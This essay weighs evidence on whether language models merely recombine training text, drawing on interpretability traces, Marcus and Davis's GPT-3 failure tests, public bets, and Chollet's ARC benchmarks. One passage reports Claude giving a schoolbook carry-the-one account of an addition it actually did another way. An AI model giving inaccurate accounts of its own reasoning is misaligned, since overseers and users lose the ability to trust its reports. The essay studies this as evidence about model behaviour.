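In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, could come from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or from two steps, Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. The researchers found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model's output changed to Sacramento. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes together.

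Another prompt gave the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A system that predicts one token at a time can therefore plan, choosing the end of a line first and writing towards it, although here it planned only one line ahead.

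The model added 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One estimated the size of the answer, somewhere near 92. The other used a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which was a plausible explanation but not what it had done.

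The addition result gives some support to both sides. The last-digit table is a set of memorised facts, as a critic would expect. But its hundred entries cover an enormous number of sums, and the researchers found the same feature active in text that didn't look like a sum, such as a list of journal volumes and their years.

These traces have serious limits. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The readable network is an imperfect copy, so it can miss mechanisms. The results also may not carry over to other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that several open models add by a method that resembles turning the hands of a clock. Another possible limit is that language models can form a representation from information in a prompt and still fail to use it when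 they need it, as Lepori and colleagues (2026, cited by Beckmann and colleagues) report.

### What each version of the claim rules out inside a model

The versions of the parrot claim differ in what they allow researchers to find in a model.

| Version | Internal finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Copying claim | The model composes new text from a represented fact or goal, and changing that fact or goal changes the text to match |
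| Word-statistics claim | Editing a represented fact changes the prediction correctly while the preceding words stay the same |
| Retrieval claim | A single mechanism produces the answers to many problems, including some without a close match in the training data |
| Known-ideas claim | The model solves problems by a method that is absent from its training text |
| No-meaning claim | In its pure form, none |

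The Othello edits contradict the word-statistics and retrieval claims, at least for that model. The couplet and the Texas edit are evidence against the copying and word-statistics claims for a real language model. None of these results is strong evidence against the known-ideas claim. Estimating a sum and working out its last digit separately is hardly a new idea, though one could argue that training led Claude to a way of adding that no textbook taught it.

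The no-meaning claim is harder to judge because people disagree about what counts as a model of the world. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition, under which a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. This is too broad by itself, because anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from the move list alone. The system must also use the representation, which only an intervention can test. Othello-GPT meets both conditions, so in this sense it has a model of its world, and Bender and her colleagues were wrong if they meant that training on sequences could never produce one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and uses Othello-GPT as a case in a general account of understanding. A defender of the no-meaning claim can answer that an Othello move expresses no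 intention to communicate, so even a perfect internal board is irrelevant to the claim.

Researchers mostly find partial models of a domain, because training rewards a model only for representing what improves its predictions. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further to write out the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict those moves. The same paper cites work that found "bags of heuristics", large collections of narrow rules, inside models trained on Othello and on arithmetic.

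Critics who cite the wrong squares and narrow rules and enthusiasts who cite the correct moves can both be reporting the evidence accurately. But narrow rules about discs and lines are not sequences from the training data, and together they can represent the board accurately. To make their disagreement testable, the two sides would have to name in advance a fact that the model should or shouldn't represent, the edit that would change it, and the output that should follow.

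## Critics' lists of failures, and the bets that followed

Well before anyone edited the board inside Othello-GPT, critics were using a much simpler test: they looked for easy questions that a model got wrong and published its answers. The best-known lists are by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there. Marcus used these failures to argue against the whole approach, not just one model, so it matters whether later models make the same kind of error.

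### Grape juice, a dining table and a bathing suit

In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 simple sentences to complete. It made two trophies plus one trophy add up to five, and it continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". GPT-3 appeared a few months later. OpenAI didn't give Marcus and Davis access to it, so a colleague ran their prompts. In August they published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

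In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell it. GPT-3 ended the story with "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half and remove the top half. In a third, a lawyer has a stained suit and a clean, expensive bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court.

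Marcus and Davis described what GPT-3 does as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting". They thought it had added the death because phrases about dying often follow phrases about being thirsty and unable to smell. This explanation applies the word-statistics claim to a single case, and it implies that the story should end much the same way whatever is in the glass.

Marcus and Davis (2020) also put all their results online in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, including those for the same story with three other liquids. They reran the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in 2022.

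| Added to the cranberry juice | Ending in 2020 | Ending in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | In the hospital | Tastes the bleach and spits it out |
| Suntan lotion | In the hospital | No effect, except perhaps an allergic reaction |
| Lubricant | In a hospital bed | Spits it out because it is too sweet |
| Grape juice | Dead | Won't taste great but will probably be fine |

GPT-3 gave the 2020 endings when the software always took the most probable token. All four were disasters, and the worst followed the only harmless liquid. When the software sampled instead, the person took a big gulp of the bleach and thought it tasted OK. Word statistics therefore seem to explain this model's behavior well. By 2022 the ending depended on the liquid, though not always sensibly. A critic could reply that "bleach" often occurs near warnings and "grape juice" doesn't, so four liquids can't settle the matter.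 But changing only one word is more informative than listing unrelated mistakes.

The full results also show how much the six published failures depended on selection. Of 157 tests, Marcus and Davis rated 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered well. They called the totals "essentially meaningless". They also ran most prompts at two settings, and for at least two of the six published failures, the other setting produced an answer they rated a success. One of these was the dining table prompt, where GPT-3 answered at the other setting that the person would have to take the table apart.

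These cases show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they don't show that it lacked the ability altogether. Marcus and Davis anticipated this reply. They found that GPT-3 called the grape juice mixture safe when they reworded the question as a multiple-choice item with an introduction. They objected that nobody could know in advance which wording would work. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on the answers, but much weaker evidence about whether the model only recombines text.

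### The same prompts two years later

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that such errors disappear as models grow. His *My Bet* (2022) describes a cycle in which somebody releases a model, a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks that it fails, a bigger model does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. Its correct answers included the total of three trophies and Greek as the language for Mykonos. He scored it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts from the MIT Technology Review article, where its answer about the lawyer still included some excuses for wearing the bathing suit.

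Davis and Marcus (2022) answered with *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, in which they ran 80 of their prompts on the newer version. They rated 50% of the answers as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, but by strict grading it improved only slightly. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about seven points, so it could explain the five-point rise.

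Davis and Marcus also pointed out that Alexander had tried only prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, so he could find improvements but not new mistakes. The 2022 version did make some. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, it said five, while the 2020 version had correctly said seven. Retesting only past failures exaggerates improvement, even if the model hasn't changed, because a model whose answers vary by chance will get some of them right on a second try. Davis and Marcus rated three of the answers to Alexander's six prompts as successes, one as flawed and two as failures.

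Both accounts can be right, because a 50% success rate on items chosen to be hard is compatible with real progress on many of them. But Alexander's conclusion that size fixes errors doesn't follow from his results, because size wasn't the only thing that had changed. By then OpenAI had also trained versions of GPT-3 on answers that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked. Some observers suspected more targeted fixes. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reports that GPT-3 had once produced nonsense when asked how Donald Trump's tweets might affect other countries, but now gave the same sensible answer every time.

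The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a model answers correctly. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on LessWrong, reports that even the original GPT-3 handled Marcus's GPT-2 questions well when the prompt presented them as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who answers "clearly and correctly". A model that continues text may give a silly answer because a silly story is a plausible continuation. Alexander made the same point about one of Marcus's prompts, in which someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, "speaks fluent" something. GPT-3 said Spanish, and Alexander thought that few Americans would mention being fluent in English.

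GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Someone who gave it all 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted judged every answer correct.

### Leaked answers or a general improvement

Marcus responded to results like this by warning that well-known examples are probably in the training data of later models, so nobody should test a model with them word for word. He also argued that the underlying problem remained whether or not later models got particular examples right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but attributed this mainly to more data about how people use word sequences. He saw no sign that the language models had acquired what he calls cognitive models of the world, and thought he and Davis could still easily make these systems fail.

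Marcus and Davis's article prints GPT-3's mistakes, so a model that copied from it would repeat them, for example by saying that the person who drank grape juice dies. The article also explains the mistakes and mentions taking the legs off the table to get it through a doorway. To benefit from these explanations, a model would have to use a comment about one answer to produce a different one, which is more than joining stored passages. If developers instead wrote correct answers to the published questions and trained a model on them, copying would be enough.

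Alexander tried to rule this out by giving the newer GPT-3 a similar question alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts, and concluded that nobody had added the answers by hand. A proper version of his check would use perhaps 100 published items and 100 fresh ones of the same types and difficulty, written after the model's training ended. The model should do much better on the published items if they leaked, and about equally well on both sets if it improved generally. With both scores near 80%, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 11 points. The fresh items would also test Marcus's second reply, because a later model should do about as badly on them as the earlier one did if the type of error persists.

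The fresh items must not be chosen by whether the model fails them. Davis's 2022 page, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, acknowledges that its results are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and it leaves out about ten correct answers to one of its stories. With enough time, a critic can compile a page like this about any model that makes mistakes.

The same problem affects the bet that Marcus offered Alexander. Marcus predicted that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Both men thought the result nearly certain, so it could hardly have shown which of them was right about what causes the failures.

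Alexander instead made his own forecasts, including a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. He also asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT, and she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A test of one child proves little, but people in this dispute rarely include a human score. Alexander argued that we don't conclude from a child's mistakes that she has no model of the world.

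The bet in *My Bet* shows how hard it can be to agree on a result. A reader called Vitor doubted that image generators would soon be able to combine the objects in a prompt correctly, for example by putting a raven with a key in its beak on a woman's shoulder. Alexander claimed victory within months, withdrew the claim after readers disputed the pictures, and announced in 2025 that he had won.

### An object on a table

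Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder prediction in a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman. He said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this because everybody finds it obvious.

This is a much better prediction than "we will find errors" because it specifies a fact, gives a reason and covers every future model of a certain kind. It also failed quickly. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question correctly, and its pretraining text ended in 2021, before LeCun spoke. Its post-training was later, so we can't completely rule out that somebody added the example. If LeCun was right that no text explains the fact, the model inferred it from texts about other things, which counts against the retrieval claim. If some text does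 explain it, the model may have learned it there, and LeCun was wrong about what text contains. The prediction fails either way, as Bender and Koller's prediction about "three plus five" did.

In 2023 LeCun suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on another of his puzzles, about a row of gears, so he sensibly wrote a new version with seven gears in a closed ring. They can't turn, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions and seven is an odd number. GPT-4 at first wrongly gave a direction of rotation, but a user got the right answer by asking it to think step by step and adding that LeCun doubted it could solve the problem. As with Marcus's prompts, one success after a helpful hint shows that the model can find the answer but doesn't show how often it will.

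### What fried eggs eat for breakfast

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions with absurd premises. Hofstadter reported the answers in *The Economist* in June 2022. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. It also gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

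A reply on LessWrong soon showed that GPT-3 could flag such questions as nonsense if the prompt warned that some of them might be. The model apparently had some information that distinguished sensible questions from absurd ones but didn't use it by default. Hofstadter was right about how GPT-3 behaved without that warning, but his further conclusion, that there were no concepts behind the answers, needed to be tested with a prompt that let the model reject a question.

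In a podcast interview about a year later, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse people soon. He was reacting to the progress of AI in general, not to better answers about fried eggs. He kept criticising the models, and in July 2023 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had produced in his voice, about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was nothing like him. His change of mind isn't a test result, though it is interesting because he had been sceptical for decades.

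*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* describes Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred poetry. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else. The prediction failed because Hofstadter had underestimated what a narrow system could achieve, and its failure supports neither side of the debate.

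### A sceptic's economics exams

A bet brought the economist Bryan Caplan closer than Marcus or Alexander to running the fresh-item test. After ChatGPT received a D on his latest labour economics exam, Caplan announced in *AI Bet!* in January 2023 that he had bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would do well on his exams by 30 January 2029. By that date, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five.

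Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and the terms allowed for inflation. If he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or another economist both he and Caplan accept, who can replace the exam with an earlier one. If more than four exams have to be thrown out, the bet is off. These terms are unusually clear, but Caplan's reason for betting had little to do with recombination. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little.

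Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. An A began at 60, and only three students had done better. Barnett graded a separate attempt in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also gave it an A, though not by a large margin. Caplan suspected at first that GPT-4 had trained on his blog post about the exam, but friends told him that it had no new training data. He didn't concede the bet, but he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%.

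Judging by its marks on that exam, GPT-4 was better at recalling arguments than at using them, roughly as a critic would expect. It got 20 out of 20 on the two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written. On the four other true-or-false questions it got 21 out of 40, and it failed to apply basic supply and demand to the wages of car mechanics.

Caplan then gave GPT-4 the first exam he had set for a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. If a leaked exam had explained the first result, the mark should have dropped. The difference between recall and application also disappeared. GPT-4 got 84% of the marks on the three questions about particular writers' arguments or findings, and 80% on the other three. It got full marks for calculating how large a population must be before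 the costs of fighting a pandemic exceed the benefits, but only 12 out of 15 for explaining an essay by Caplan himself.

This is fairly good evidence against a strict retrieval claim, but the sample is only six questions. The result is also compatible with the known-ideas claim, because the new questions were based on existing economics. GPT-4 also lost marks for not giving Caplan's own opinion that the point of an experiment with a universal basic income would be to show people that the policy is misguided.

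GPT-4 did much worse on another economist's exam. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that it scored 4 out of 90 on questions from recent final exams in Landsburg's second-year course at the University of Rochester, while the older ChatGPT scored zero. Since the same model could be top of one economics class and bottom of another in the same year, a critic and an enthusiast could each have chosen the exam that suited them. That is a good reason to fix the exam in advance, as Caplan and Barnett did.

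### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

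At these odds, the bet is financially worthwhile for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000 ≈ 0.91). Marcus could think he would probably lose and still find it attractive, so the odds are evidence of Brundage's confidence but not of Marcus's. Even Brundage's confidence is uncertain, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Brundage a 17% chance.

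A panel of judges, chosen by mutual agreement, will decide the bet. They may consult anyone and take months to reach a decision. They will judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources, suggested as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. The tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics so that the result wouldn't depend on hardware.

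No ruling is due before the deadline, so the middle column is a rough estimate. The last column gives the version of the recombination claim that most clearly implies a language model can't do the task.

| Task | Position in October 2026 | Version that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Some models accept long videos, but people would have to judge the humour | Retrieval claim |
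| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably close, since many novels fit into a single prompt | Retrieval claim |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | The prose is less of a problem than unsupported facts | None |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Open, partly because "almost any" is so broad | Retrieval claim |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can check citations, but courts still receive invented ones | None |
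| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" is | Copying and retrieval claims |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No agreed example | None clearly |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No agreed example | None clearly |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | No agreed example | Known-ideas claim |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Fast progress, but the bet requires a perfect score | Word-statistics claim |

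Brundage loses the bet if AI fails at more than two tasks. Even if AI does everything else, it must also do one of the three prize-level tasks, each of which requires little or no human involvement. The outcome may therefore depend on whether a few judges think a machine's novel deserved a Pulitzer. A novel can be excellent without using any technique that is new to literature, so the known-ideas claim doesn't imply that Marcus will win. And if AI made a Nobel-calibre discovery but failed at films, video games and bug-free code, Marcus would win the bet even though the discovery would refute that claim.

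The proof task originally covered arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on results already in computer-checked libraries, or that need only a limited amount of extra reading, and set the test at 20 papers. A system has to succeed on all 20, so one that handles 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and one that handles 99% would pass 82%. Marcus and Brundage have not yet set the number of pages of extra reading allowed, and the judges have the final say.

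### Marcus's yearly forecasts

Marcus has published other forecasts, usually around the new year, and many of them have been right. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make stupid mistakes, reason unreliably and state false things fluently. He also predicted that it would not be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI largely confirmed the predictions about errors the following March, when it acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the model invented facts and made errors of reasoning.

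In March 2024 he forecast that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no huge advance, price wars, modest profits and no reliable way to stop models inventing facts. He later counted the forecast as a success. GPT-5 didn't appear until August 2025, and prices did fall sharply. But his estimate of the number of models was too low. The programmer Simon Willison counted 18 organisations whose models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard by the end of 2024. Whether there was a huge advance is a matter of opinion, because the first reasoning models came out that autumn and did far better on problems such as disguised Blocksworld.

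Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, with varying levels of confidence. He was most confident, among other things, that AGI would not arrive, that models would keep inventing facts and making reasoning errors, that AI agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses, and that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. At the end of the year he wrote that things had gone much as he expected. A LessWrong post from February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argues that he was listing failures that newer models had already overcome. Even if he was wrong about what current models could do, he could still be right that the next year's models would not be AGI.

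For 2026 he predicted, among other things, that AGI would not arrive that year or the next, household robots would remain mostly demonstrations, no country would have a decisive lead and the public backlash would grow. He also expected people to look back on 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but said valuations might rise before they fell, so rising prices in 2026 wouldn't prove him wrong. With almost three months of the year left, it is too early for a final score.

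Very few of these forecasts follow from the claim that models only recombine their training text. Price wars depend on competition, profits depend on costs, and a backlash could happen whether models recombine or not. The forecasts about errors are more relevant, but a system that had learned general methods imperfectly would also make errors, so their success is only weak evidence for the claim. A forecast that followed from the claim would have given a failure rate. In 2022, for instance, Marcus could have predicted that GPT-4 would still fail 40% of fresh questions of the kind he and Davis had written, as the newer GPT-3 had failed 40% of their old ones. At that rate, GPT-4 would have had about one chance in 2,000 of correctly answering all 15 prompts that Alexander quoted. It answered them all correctly, but they had been public for years, so a fair test would have needed new ones.

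## François Chollet's ARC puzzles

Marcus and Davis published their questions, so later models could train on them. François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, built a test that would be harder to leak. In November 2019, before GPT-3 came out, he published a collection of puzzles with a theory of what they measured, but kept 200 of the puzzles secret.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning in general, but a chess program can play well without that ability.

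He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it did not know before. Without the weights and averages, his formula for one task is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, but one needs ten rounds and the other needs a million, the first is more intelligent.

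*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, suggests that this kind of efficiency may not cover everything people mean by intelligence, but treats it as a sign of intelligence. The second point is enough for the argument about recombination, because a system that only retrieves stored material should fail when nothing it has stored fits the task.

### One puzzle in words

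Chollet called his collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. A simplified version with a single row shows the reasoning involved. Let 0 stand for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, and suppose there are three examples:

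| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| 0 2 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 1 |
| 2 0 1 0 0 | 0 2 1 0 0 |

"Move red three places to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move red to the fourth place" fits the first two but not the third. "Move red to the right until it touches blue" fits all three. But in the test input, 1 0 0 2 0, blue is on the left, so the solver has to realise that the direction isn't part of the rule and answer 1 2 0 0 0.

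Chollet tried in several ways to make stored patterns useless. Every puzzle has its own rule, and he didn't generate most of them with a program, because a developer could have worked out how the program made them. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, counting and symmetry, and they contain no language. Guessing was also hopeless, because the solver had three attempts to get every square right, and a grid of typical size (9 by 10 squares in ten colours) can be filled in 10⁹⁰ ways.

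### Language models as stores of small programs

In his October 2023 post *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet compares a language model to a database of millions of "vector programs", learned functions that transform the model's numerical representations of text. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" select a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The database is continuous, so a model can also produce things that lie between its stored examples.

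In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*), Chollet distinguished two things that people call reasoning. One is fetching a stored program and running it with new values. The other is building a new program, during the task, from pieces of existing ones. He thought language models could do only the first. When Patel pointed out that the models got about 95% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Chollet called it "a memorization benchmark".

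Chollet's claim about language models is a retrieval claim, but the model retrieves a method instead of an answer. Under this claim, a model can solve any number of new sums, but not a puzzle that no single stored program fits. Chollet's second kind of reasoning is a form of recombination. He complained that models couldn't recombine when they needed to, whereas most critics complain that models only recombine. A high score on ARC would count against his claim about language models but not against the known-ideas claim, because every puzzle combines familiar notions such as "towards" and "touching".

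### Three tests and their scores

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions and tests new models. The foundation now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and has added two newer versions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Infer a rule from examples | The same, with more steps | Learn a game without instructions |
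| Early score | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) |
| Later score | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| High score | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 92.5% (July 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC Prize officially tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks. It doesn't publish these tasks but has to send them to the companies' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak. As of early October 2026, GPT-6 Astra still appears to have the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3.

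### What Chollet said before and after o3

For almost five years the results fitted Chollet's account well. Language models did worse on ARC-AGI-1 than simple programs that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. One of these programs won the first competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%, and brute-force search eventually reached up to 50%. The test's weakness was that a method with no intelligence in Chollet's sense could solve perhaps half of it.

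Patel asked whether a score of 80% within a year would mean language models were on track for AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that it would happen. If it did, he would want to know how the model had reached that score, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be using memorisation. He would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting to tasks that were new relative to its training data.

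Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", which he described as the inability to recombine knowledge while working on a task.

Chollet still described the older models' method as "memorize, fetch, apply" and argued that nobody could have got o3's results by putting more computing power into GPT-4. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, perhaps with another model rating them, and so built a new program in ordinary language for each puzzle. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o1 more simply, as a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as a continuation of the same approach.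 If McAleese is right, Chollet's doubts about "an LLM" reaching 80% were mistaken, and the main changes were in the training and the time spent reasoning.

By March 2026 the restriction to pretraining was explicit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation with Chollet as benchmark designer, states that base models without extra reasoning can only memorise and interpolate, and that even the latest ones do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. It says that reasoning models have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but that this depends on their base models knowing the subject well and on a program being able to check the answers. Kambhampati's group revised its account of planning similarly after o1. Chollet's revised claim can be tested, since a base model that did well on ARC-AGI-1 without special practice would contradict it.

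### Practice and cost

ARC Prize tested a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on about 300 puzzles, 75% of the public training set. This was allowed, because Chollet had published those puzzles partly for developers to use. The training is unlikely to explain the whole score, since the test puzzles had different rules. In the interview with Patel, Chollet described a small model by Jack Cole that had practised on millions of generated puzzles. It scored about 35%, and would have scored only 1% to 2% without further training on each puzzle during the test. But OpenAI gave no other details of o3's training, and when the results came out, ARC Prize hadn't tested a version of o3 without the puzzle training.

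Cost was a separate objection. By ARC Prize's later estimate, o3 cost $26 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, while a person would solve a puzzle for about $5. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and argued that this supports Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. But his 2019 formula counts knowledge and experience, and he mentioned computing and energy only as possible additions. A solution can also be new even if it is expensive, and the improvement with more samples suggests, if anything, that o3 was searching for answers and not just retrieving them.

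### ARC-AGI-2 and millions of practice puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but required more steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 Chollet suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computing power. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 3.0%. ARC Prize had tested a different version in December, so this score doesn't directly test his forecast, but he was right that the new puzzles would be much harder for o3.

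o3's low score on ARC-AGI-2 does not prove that it had relied on stored patterns, because errors accumulate over longer problems, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people ten times as long as an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. If, as a very crude comparison, solving one is like solving ten ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, a solver that gets each of the ten right 75.7% of the time would succeed about 6% of the time (0.757¹⁰).

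Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation explains how a model could get that score without adapting to anything new. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of rounds, most test puzzles would resemble one the model had practised. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose.

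Its main evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning in an earlier test. The model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the right colours in ARC, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but much weaker evidence that practice explains the score. The colour code appears in a lot of public material about ARC, so a model could learn it without seeing millions of generated puzzles.

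Chollet had raised this objection with Patel before o3 existed, so it was not an excuse made up after the fact. But it also reveals a failure of ARC's original design. In 2019 he had written that nobody should be able to practise for a good intelligence test, and that ARC's puzzles were hard to generate artificially. The second claim stopped being true once models could write and check new puzzles themselves.

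If practice explains the high scores, the same models should do badly on a test that looks different. When ARC-AGI-3 came out a month after Gemini's result, the best model scored 0.50%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares and can press a few keys or select a square, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. In its *Leaderboard* notes, ARC Prize describes the earlier versions as tests of "passive" intelligence, in contrast to this interactive one.

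The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the number a fairly good human tester needed on a level and a is the number the model needed, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a limit slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that matched people on the first level and then got stuck would score only 1/15, or 6.7%.

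A score of 0.50% is very low, but the claim that "humans can solve 100%" doesn't mean that a typical person completes every game. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept the games that at least two of them completed. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones.

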